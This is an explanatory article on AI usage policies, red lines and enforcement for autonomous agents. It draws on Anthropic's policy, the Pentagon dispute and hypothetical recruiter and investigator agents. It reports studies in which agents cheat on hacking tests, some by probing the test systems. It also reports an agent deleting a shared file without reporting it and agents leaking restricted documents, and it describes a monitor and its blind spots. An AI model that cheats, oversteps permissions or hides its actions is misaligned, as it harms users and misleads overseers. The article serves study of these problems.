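# Maintaining usage restrictions and red lines for autonomous AI agents under commercial pressure

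## What are usage restrictions and red lines, and whom do they bind?

A company that trains an AI model, called its developer, sells access to it under a published usage policy. The policy covers what customers may do with the model, and customers accept it as part of their contract. A usage restriction is any prohibition or condition in the policy or in a contract with a particular customer. Developers lift some restrictions for some customers. Red lines are the few restrictions that developers say they will not lift for any customer at any price. Maintaining restrictions and red lines is harder in 2026 than it was a few years ago because models now often work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task over many steps, and because governments and large companies want to use the models on looser terms.

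### One restriction, from the developer to the agent

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, forbids users to monitor a person's location, online activities, communications or associations without that person's consent. This includes analyzing previously collected data. Suppose a private investigation firm wants an agent that searches posts and location records and reports each morning where a certain man has been. The firm gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that offers models from many developers, rather than from Anthropic's website.

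Amazon runs the computers, but the firm's contract over what it may do with Claude is with Anthropic. AWS's terms page, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, names Anthropic as the seller, and a customer who uses Claude there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. (AWS itself sells some other developers' models on Bedrock, such as Alibaba's Qwen.) The firm promises that it and its users will follow the Usage Policy. It also promises to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its use, takes responsibility for all activity under its account, and agrees to defend Anthropic if a third party sues over a use that broke the policy. Anthropic may suspend the firm's access if it reasonably believes that the firm or one of its users is breaking the policy, but the terms do not oblige it to.

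Anthropic would not necessarily know either. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, the firm must follow Amazon's policies as well as Anthropic's, but Anthropic normally has no access on Bedrock to what customers type or what the model returns. It can read the firm's morning reports only if the firm uses a "Covered Model", a class that Anthropic designates and for which it may keep and review the data for safety.

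An employee who starts an agent may never have signed anything with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy counts anyone who submits an input as a user, including people who use another company's product with Claude inside, but the employee's firm agreed to the terms and is responsible for its staff. A private person with a Claude account has a direct contract with Anthropic, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which includes the policy. The agent itself is not a party to these agreements. Under the Usage Policy, whoever builds or deploys the agent is responsible for what it does, including through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists tracking people's online behaviour without notice or consent among its examples of prohibited uses. The people tracked are not parties to any of these contracts, and none of the promises in them are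 made to those people.

Government agencies often get access to Claude through a contractor. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense. Other agencies buy through resellers such as Carahsoft. Anthropic's terms for Carahsoft orders apply the version of the Usage Policy in force on the order's start date. Commercial customers on Bedrock don't get a fixed version, because Anthropic can change their terms 30 days after posting new ones.

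The agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does between human decisions or approvals, affects how far the employee's instruction determines what happens next. An agent that asks before every search has little autonomy, while one that works through the night and delivers a finished dossier has a good deal. In Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, the company describes agents that retrieve information, run code and plan open-ended tasks, in some configurations with minimal user input, and accepts that this carries more risk than a chatbot's answers.

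### Five layers

A usage policy is only one of the barriers meant to keep customers from forbidden uses. It helps to distinguish five of them, because they differ in who writes them and who can change them.

| Layer | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Everyone within its reach, the developer included | The same public bodies |
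| General usage policy | The developer | Customers and their users | The developer alone |
| Customer-specific contract terms | Developer and customer | Those two parties | Normally both, by agreement |
| Behaviour trained into the model | The developer | Nobody; it is a tendency of the model and not a promise | The developer, by training or supplying a different model |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer alone |

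The first two both apply to the investigation firm. Anthropic's usage policy forbids illegal use in general, as well as some things the law may allow. Depending on where the firm works, much of what it wants from public posts and purchased location data may be lawful, but the policy still forbids it.

Customer-specific terms can loosen or tighten the general restrictions. Anthropic wrote an addendum for military and intelligence customers that removes some of the civilian restrictions. According to Anthropic, it permits, for example, the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the general policy would not allow. Such a permission is an exception, which allows a named customer or class of customers to do what the general policy forbids.

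Written permission is of little use if the model refuses the work, so the fourth layer has to change too. Anthropic supplies national security customers with separate models, called Claude Gov, that are less prone to refuse requests about classified documents or military operations. Developers also add other safeguards around a trained model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. These technical measures do not match the written rules exactly. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not necessarily mean they have violated the policy, and a model can also comply with a request that the policy forbids. In its complaint, the company argued that the policy gives it no special ability to control or oversee what the government does with Claude. It had a reason to say so, because the Pentagon was accusing it of seeking a veto over military operations,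 but the claim is accurate, since the policy is a contract term and cannot block any use by itself.

The safety framework is the layer that newcomers most often confuse with the usage policy. A usage policy restrains customers, whereas a safety framework is a set of published promises by a developer about its own conduct as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to publishing reports on its models' risks and maintaining defences against their use for chemical and biological weapons, among other things. Those defences include classifiers and access controls, so a safety framework can also commit a developer to policing some of its customers. The private investigator's agent would fall outside Anthropic's framework, because the framework deals with catastrophic risks and Anthropic leaves other harms to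 the Usage Policy.

Anthropic calls the framework "voluntary" and "a living document". Its *Usage Policy Update* of August 2025 also calls its customer rules "a living document". The framework's changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

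Customers and members of the public who rely on either document are therefore relying on text that its author can rewrite. Anthropic offers to email people when it updates the Usage Policy, but this gives them no right to object. Developers now have somewhat less freedom to change their safety frameworks, because lawmakers have begun to build on them. GovAI says such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Where a statute adopts a promise from a framework, the developer can no longer drop it simply by publishing a new version.

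### How current usage policies are built

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy has three parts.

The longest part of Anthropic's usage policy, the Universal Usage Standards, lists outright prohibitions under fifteen headings, ranging from attacks on critical infrastructure to fraud and sexually explicit content. It includes the ban on tracking, in a section that also forbids customers to use Claude for predictive policing or to decide whom to arrest. It also includes the ban on weapons, which covers software for targeting and fire control. Anthropic created this grouping in 2024 by merging separate lists of prohibited uses and prohibited business cases, as it explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024).

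The second part, the High-risk Use Case Requirements, allows some uses under certain conditions. It covers recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. For example, an employer may have an agent rank job applicants, but a qualified person with authority to change the ranking must review it before the employer acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI was involved. Where the law allows, decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, do not need this review. Separate conditions apply when Claude controls machinery that could hurt someone and no human approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on things like speed or dose must be enforced by the equipment or by a controller that does not depend on the model's output.

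The Additional Use Case Guidelines come last and are short. Chatbots and agents that deal with the public must disclose that they are AI, products for children must meet extra requirements, and agents must comply with the rest of the policy. Anthropic thus applies its existing rules to agents here instead of writing a separate code for them, and it makes the user responsible.

The *Usage policies* (2026) of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have been in force since 20 November and cover similar ground in fewer words. They group prohibitions under aims such as protecting people and respecting privacy. Customers may not monitor or profile individuals without authorisation, or automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. They also need OpenAI's approval before using its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited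 Use Policy* (2024) is even shorter. It has a one-line ban on tracking people without consent and a rule comparable to OpenAI's on human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk domains. It does not mention weapons or agents, but its bans on violence and illegal activity would apply to a customer who used a Google model to build a bomb.

The three companies differ more in how they allow exceptions. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It also runs programmes that let customers apply for looser safeguards for some security and biology work. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to specific partners, each for an approved use under stated conditions. Google's clause is the widest. It allows Google to make exceptions for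 educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or wherever substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, but does not specify who weighs the benefits against the harms or how.

### Red lines and the pressure on them

A red line is a restriction to which the developer says it makes no exceptions, whereas an ordinary restriction can be relaxed for some customers. A rule's heading does not reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic describes its Universal Usage Standards as applying to all users and all uses, yet in the same document it reserves the power to adapt restrictions for governments, without excluding any of the standards. The policy does not use the term "red line". OpenAI's text comes closer to identifying one. After describing its exceptions for national security work, OpenAI adds that all customers must still comply with its requirements on human judgement over the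 use of force and with its prohibition on mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's red lines became clear in its negotiations with the Pentagon. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the customer use the model for anything the law allows. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to nearly all of it but refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic defines as weapons that may kill without human oversight. Both restrictions are much narrower than Anthropic's general policy, which bars customers from tracking even one person without consent or developing any weapon. Anthropic gave up the rest of those broader bans for this customer.

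A red line also differs from a legal prohibition. No developer can permit a customer to produce child sexual abuse material, because the law forbids it regardless of the contract. A red line depends on the developer's own refusal to sell, and it matters mainly where the law is unclear or doesn't address a use. If the surveillance that Anthropic feared were plainly illegal, an "all lawful uses" clause would already exclude it. Anthropic argued that it could not rely on the law to exclude such surveillance, because Congress wrote the existing rules before anyone could imagine the speed and scale at which AI can analyze personal data.

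A developer can refuse a use to every customer at any price and still permit it later. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on grounds of reliability. It said that it had not trained or tested Claude for that use, and that "at least at present" the model could not do it responsibly without human oversight. A developer that draws a line on those grounds can move it when the model improves and still claim to have kept its word. The objection to mass surveillance is less likely to lapse as models improve, because a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes but would also make the surveillance more effective.

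Commercial pressure is whatever makes a restriction expensive for a developer to keep. A large customer may insist on looser terms, a rival may offer them, or investors may expect revenue that the restriction prevents. The Pentagon could apply the first two pressures together. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. A private buyer could have said the same, but Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which only a government can do.

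## What changes when a model acts for hours instead of answering?

Violations of a usage restriction are harder to detect when a model acts for hours, even if nobody is pressing the developer to loosen the restriction. When a chatbot answers a question, a reviewer can compare the request and the answer with the policy. An agent may take thousands of actions in one run, and the run as a whole can violate the policy even though each action looks ordinary.

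Agents can also handle much longer jobs than they could a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

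Those hours measure how long the task would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it takes fewer actions. An agent might therefore finish in one night a job that would take a person more than three working days.

METR's update also included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Noticing that research has turned into surveillance is probably closer to those tasks than to programming, since no automatic test shows when it happens.

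### Harm in the action

A reviewer can tell that a nerve gas recipe is dangerous by reading it, but most of what an AI agent writes while it works is routine, such as searches, file paths, and commands to copy or delete something. A delete command doesn't show whether someone else needs the file. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

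With a chatbot, a person also has to act on the output before it has an effect. A chatbot can draft a threatening email, but someone has to send it. An agent with access to the mailbox can send the email itself, and a reviewer who reads it the next morning is too late to stop it.

The guidance on agents that Anthropic added in August 2025 mostly lists prohibited acts. Besides surveillance, it covers harmful content, "scaled abuse" and unauthorised access to systems. Scaled abuse includes overwhelming servers, reporting people in bulk through complaint systems and running many accounts to escape detection. Reporting one abusive post is a normal use of a complaint system. Volume turns reporting into abuse, but the guidance sets no number at which that happens. Other items depend on whether the agent has permission. The same command to install monitoring software can be routine maintenance on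 a company's own server and a break-in on someone else's. Anthropic describes the list as illustrative and promises to extend it as agents develop.

### A recruiter's agent and 300 applicants

Suppose a recruiter tells an agent built on Claude to research 300 applicants for a sales job and recommend 20 for interview. The request contains nothing that Anthropic forbids. The table compares steps the agent might choose with the surveillance examples in Anthropic's guidance.

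| What the agent does | Relevant rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the CVs that applicants sent | None | Permitted |
| Looks up claimed licences in a public register | None that clearly applies | Probably permitted |
| Reads each applicant's professional profile once | No monitoring of online activities without notification or consent | Unclear: one look may not be monitoring, and the job advert may have given notice |
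| Reads two years of posts on personal accounts | The same | Prohibited unless applicants had notice or consented |
| Runs photographs through a face-search site to find other accounts | No facial recognition software or websites | Prohibited; the rule mentions no exception for consent |
| Writes a page on each person that covers an apparent illness or a recent divorce | No profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances | Prohibited |
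| Contacts some applicants on other platforms because of what it found there | No mass surveillance across several sites in order to send messages or take targeted action | Prohibited if research on 300 people counts as mass surveillance, a term the guidance does not define |

The results depend on how one interprets some short phrases, and the recruiter's lawyer could contest several of them. The face search is easy to judge, because a reviewer who saw only that action would know it broke the rule.

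A violation in the written profile is harder to catch because the agent can reveal someone's illness without ever searching for it. It may find an eight-month gap in a CV, then a public fundraising page under the same name, then a photograph from a charity run for a particular disease. Each of these might turn up in a routine check of someone's work history. The violation occurs when the agent puts them together on one page, so reviewing each search separately would miss it.

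Scale also matters. A recruiter could always have done this by hand for one candidate, but it would have taken an afternoon, and hardly anyone would have done it for 300. The labour involved used to prevent much of what the policy now has to prevent. The recruiter's firm, which deployed the agent, is responsible for a health profile that nobody there asked for.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested a simple office version of this problem. In one case, a user has an agent read an overview written for a business partner, then a confidential quarterly report, and then asks it to send the partner a summary of both. The agent is allowed to read both documents but not to send the report's contents outside the company. Across seven such cases and five models, the agents violated the policy 34 times out of 35.

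### Facts that never reach the model

Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, call a wider class of failures "policy-invisible violations". In these cases, the user asks for an action that makes sense in the conversation but breaks a rule, and the model's input lacks the fact needed to recognize the violation. In their opening example, a user asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files: a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet is a headcount-planning document that only human resources (HR) and managers may see, and HR had put it in the folder temporarily.

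To measure how often this happens, they wrote 120 cases about email and file sharing in a fictional company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. In 60 cases, doing what the user asked would break a company rule. The other 60 were similar in structure, but the document or recipient was permitted. No file name or contact entry showed that a restriction existed. They used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's request, to tell each model to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. Human reviewers then read all 600 records.

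The agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky trials, or 95.3%. Wu and Gong then repeated the experiment with the company's general rules in the system prompt, still without specifying which files or people they covered. Violations fell to 122 of 300, or 40.7%.

| Model | Violations in 60 risky cases, no rules in the prompt | Violations with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
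| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |

The size of the drop is a little surprising, since the models still couldn't look up what they needed to know. Most likely, the rules made them more cautious, and the contents of some documents gave them something to guess from. That caution may also have led them to refuse a good deal of legitimate work, but the study provides little evidence of how much. The violation rate in the 60 safe cases hardly changed (6.0% before, 5.7% after), and it doesn't count refusals. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, barely improved.

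The percentages themselves should not be taken as rates for real offices. 

Wu and Gong wrote the cases to expose this failure, the prompt pushed the models to act, and newer models have since replaced all five. A more capable model would not necessarily do much better, though, because it would still lack the same information. It could ask the user, but the user in the onboarding example didn't know about the restriction either.

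The study concerns a company's rules about its own documents, but the same gap exists for a developer's usage policy and may be wider. Whether the recruiter's agent may read an applicant's posts depends on whether the applicant had notice or agreed. A company's database usually records who may open a file, but there may be no record of the applicant's consent for the agent to check. Wu and Gong also assumed an honest user, but a customer who wants to break the policy can tell the agent that everyone has consented.

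### When the rule is in plain view

Agents also break rules stated in their prompts. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking exercises and audited all 1,518 runs. When the prompt did not mention cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by finding the published solution online. When the prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under that prompt, and four cheated more than they had without the warning. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. In both this study and Wu and Gong's, written instructions prevented most violations, but too many remained to rely on instructions alone.

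Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, addresses this behaviour. It covers how Microsoft trains its own models to behave and does not bind customers. It requires models to rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training. The document is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

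The rule about failing is commercially awkward because customers pay for finished work, and a rival's model that finds a way around an obstacle will look better to anyone who counts only completed tasks. The rule also helps only when the model has the relevant facts. It would not have stopped the assistant that shared the onboarding folder, because that assistant was not trying to work around anything.

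Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It tests each model in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

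These rates measure the agent's conduct, not the customer's. An agent that never cheats will still compile a dossier on someone's former wife at a customer's request if its safeguards don't stop it, and Gray Swan's cheating test would not count this as cheating. A low rate mainly protects customers who mean to follow the policy.

### Small chances over long runs

Even a very reliable agent is likely to breach its policy if it acts often enough. Suppose each action has a 0.05% chance of a breach. (This number is invented. Gray Swan's rates can't replace it because they are per run, not per action.) If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a run of *n* actions is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ, which is about 2.5% for 50 actions and about 63% for 2,000. The recruiter's agent would reach 2,000 actions with seven per applicant. To lower the chance of a breach in a 2,000-action run to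 2.5%, the developer would have to cut the chance per action to about 0.00125%, a fortieth of the original rate.

Real actions are not independent. If the agent wrongly concludes at the start that the applicants have consented, it will carry the mistake into every later search. At an average of one breach per 2,000 actions, a run of 2,000 independent actions has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If a single early mistake decides everything, only one run in 2,000 contains a breach, but every action in that run is one. If breaches instead tend to fall in different runs, the chance can rise from 63% towards 100%. The same average can therefore mean frequent small violations or rare runs that go thoroughly wrong, and the rare runs are harder to find by sampling.

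### Approval and the shrinking of oversight

A person could approve each action, but at 20 seconds per approval, 2,000 actions would take just over 11 hours, which could well be longer than the run itself. Few customers will pay for that. Customers can instead approve whole categories of action in advance, review only the final result, or approve each action without checking it. Wu and Gong warn that confirmation "encourages mindless approval under volume", though this is their judgement and they did not test it.

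Approval rates alone would not show whether users review agents' actions carefully, because a rate of 95% could mean that users have stopped reading or that the agent rarely proposes anything objectionable. A better test would insert some forbidden actions into the approval queue and count how many of them users caught. Even a user who reads carefully can't catch a forbidden action without knowing the relevant fact. For example, the person who asked for the onboarding folder to go to the new engineer would have approved the transfer.

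Usage policies often rely on human oversight at this point. Microsoft's older *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* told customers to "implement meaningful human oversight" where appropriate. Anthropic's current policy is more specific about hiring and requires a qualified person with authority to change a ranking to review it before the employer acts. Suppose the recruiter receives one-page summaries of 300 candidates, 20 of whom are recommended. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take ten hours. The recruiter reads the 20, finds them sensible and clicks "approve". A qualified person with the necessary authority has looked at the ranking, but no one has read the summaries of the 280 rejected candidates.

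Whether that satisfies the policy depends on what "review" means. How long the reviewer spent and how often the reviewer changed the result would be better evidence than a signature. The red lines on weapons have the same weakness. Anthropic's depends on human oversight and OpenAI's on human judgement over the use of force. An operator who has a few seconds to confirm each of several hundred targets could formally satisfy either one while deciding very little.

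### Why agents may be easier to govern

On the other hand, misuse of an agent can be easier to investigate than misuse of a chatbot. When a chatbot gives advice, the user may be the only person who ever knows what was done with it. An agent acts through tools, and the software that runs those tools can log every file it opens and every message it sends. An investigator can reconstruct the recruiter's project from such a log, including the step where a work history became a health profile. A human researcher with a browser and a notebook leaves a much less complete record.

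The customer can also limit which tools and data the agent can access. If the recruiter's agent can open only the application files and a licence register, it can't read personal posts or use a face-search site, regardless of its prompt or how poor the model's judgement is. The agent will also miss legitimate public information. But no one has to approve 2,000 actions, and a 0.05% chance of a forbidden search falls to zero if the agent can't search.

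Wu and Gong tested a more flexible version of this idea, a program called Sentinel that sits between the agent and its tools. Sentinel has a map of the company's people and documents, including restrictions that the model never sees. When the agent tries to send an email, Sentinel works out who would receive what information, records that on a copy of the map, and checks the copy against seven rules. It then allows the email, blocks it or asks the user. It also tracks what the agent has read, so it can catch the partner summary even though both readings were harmless.

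On the records from the first experiment, Sentinel was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that searched the visible text for things like prices and salary terms. Sentinel raised five false alarms and missed 37 violations. Many of the misses involved important material or violations that built up over several steps, so Sentinel is still weak at detecting a forbidden project made up of permitted steps. It also had a complete map, which few companies have. When Wu and Gong removed half of the people and documents from the map, Sentinel caught only about 52% of violations on average.

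If a customer wants to obey the policy, logs and narrow permissions probably offset much of the difficulty that agents add. But the customer usually controls both. A private investigation firm that wants to track a man online will give its agent whatever access the job requires, and on a service such as Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic normally won't see the log.

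## How are restrictions enforced, and where does enforcement fail?

A developer can act on a violation only if it learns of one, and how much it can learn depends on where the model runs. If the private investigation firm opens an account directly with Anthropic instead of using Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic runs the model on its own service and can use all its enforcement measures against the firm's tracking agent.

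### From vetting to termination

Vetting happens before any use, so it can only show the developer who the customer is and what the customer says it will do. Anthropic began asking some users for proof of identity in April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Its programmes for security and biology work require more, since applicants must qualify before they get looser safeguards. Vetting takes staff time and loses some sales, because a customer in a hurry may go to a rival that asks fewer questions. The investigation firm would probably pass, because its trade is legal and Anthropic does not exclude any line of business as such. The identity check could still be useful later, because a banned customer would need someone else's identity to come back.

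Once the firm starts work, the model's trained refusals are the next barrier. The model has access to the conversation and whatever its tools return, but not to the firm's other accounts or to what the firm does with a report. It might refuse to follow a man's movements and then agree to find his current address so that a court can serve him papers. A refusal costs the developer almost nothing, but a mistaken one annoys a legitimate customer. In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

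Classifiers process much the same text as the model and can stop an answer before it reaches the user. However, they use computing power on every request, even harmless ones, and make mistakes that customers notice. After a backlash, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). These notices let honest customers rephrase the request or apply for an exception, but they also help dishonest customers learn which wording to avoid.

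Account-level monitoring covers multiple sessions. One search for a man's gym means little, but forty consecutive morning reports on him look like surveillance. To find that pattern, the developer has to keep and process data on its customers' activity, which many businesses dislike. Anthropic also uses a narrower check that compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, but it describes this only for its "first-party services", the ones it runs itself. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a second source of leads.

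Human investigators can also look outside the account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators take leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. An investigator could read the firm's website, see that it advertises discreet tracking of spouses, and understand at once what the forty reports were for. Human investigation is probably the most reliable step and the most expensive per case.

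Anthropic can then warn the firm, or throttle (slow down), limit, suspend or terminate its account. Its policy allows any of these on suspicion of a violation. A warning takes little effort and lets an innocent customer explain, but it also gives a guilty one time to save its files. Throttling works against abuse that depends on volume, such as spam, but would hardly affect a dossier on one man. Suspension costs Anthropic revenue and, if the customer has built Claude into its own product, also cuts off people who did nothing wrong. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes companies losing access for the whole organisation, and questions whether appeals and billing keep up when that happens.

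A developer can end its relationship with a customer, but the customer keeps everything the agent has already produced. To get any further remedy, the developer has to go to court, which is slow, expensive and public.

### Why most alarms are false

Developers automate much of this sequence because they have too many users to watch by hand. But prohibited use is rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

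Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are prohibited. Its detector catches 95% of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (These figures are invented, but a detector this good would be respectable.)

| | Prohibited sessions | Permitted sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

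Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. If the developer suspended an account at every alarm, it would interrupt about 105 permitted sessions for each prohibited one.

The largest customers would also get the most false alarms. A customer with one permitted session a day has a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, while a company with 500 has a 99.3% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. Automatic suspension at the first alarm would cut off nearly every large customer on its first day. No developer could run a business that way, so it would have to treat large accounts differently, probably by having someone review them before suspending them. That is sensible, but it leaves the decision to people who know how much the customer pays.

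Reviewing all 10,094 alarms by hand would also be expensive. At ten minutes each, they would take about 1,680 hours, a full day's work for 210 people. To make half the alarms correct without losing any of the 95 correct ones, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% of permitted sessions to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500.

Looking at accounts instead of single sessions helps a good deal. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and the 100 prohibited sessions all come from ten of them. If the developer reviews only accounts with three or more alarms, it will almost certainly find all ten violators, along with about 11 innocent accounts. Nearly half of the flagged accounts would be violators, and one person could review them all in a morning.

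That result depends on false alarms occurring at random, but in practice they cluster around certain customers. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses will look like a hacker every day, and a newspaper researching a politician will look a bit like the investigation firm. These customers would exceed any alarm-count threshold. Violators can also stay below the threshold by spreading their work over many accounts.

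The same detector works much better on common violations. If 10,000 of the million sessions were prohibited, it would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so almost half of its alarms would be correct. Automatic enforcement is therefore easier to justify against spam, which is common, than against covert surveillance by a paying business, which is presumably rare. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking one answer by mistake delays a customer by a few minutes, so a developer can accept many false alarms there, especially where a missed case could help someone make a biological weapon. Suspending a hospital's account by mistake is much worse, so a suspension needs better evidence than an alarm.

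### What the published figures show

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million account bans for the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, the company reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals.

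Only 3.3% of the appeals in that last period succeeded, and the reversals amount to 0.12% of the bans. These figures can't establish that Anthropic rarely makes mistakes, because most banned users never appeal, and someone who loses a free account may just open one with another company. The totals also include bans for breaking other terms or for using Claude from an unsupported country. They don't show how many banned accounts belonged to paying businesses, which would be the most useful number for judging enforcement under commercial pressure.

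Anthropic's investigators work on a far smaller scale. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Mishcon de Reya also highlights the finding that cyberattacks are becoming more autonomous.

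Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that some of the surveillance was done for states. People were therefore using Claude for surveillance and weapons work, the two areas that Anthropic's red lines concern.

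The Next Web also reports that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Stronger safeguards on those models may explain this, but so might their shorter time on the market or misuse that Anthropic hasn't found. A report of this kind can only count the operations that investigators caught, so it shows that enforcement happens but not how much misuse gets through.

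### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Most of the accounts in these reports belonged to people a developer would be glad to lose. In 2025, however, Microsoft had to decide what to do about a military customer. The case mainly concerned cloud storage, with some AI services, but Microsoft's terms work the same way as a usage policy.

In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said its first review had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. For the review, Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It acknowledged that the review had a large gap, because the company cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers and had no view of the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

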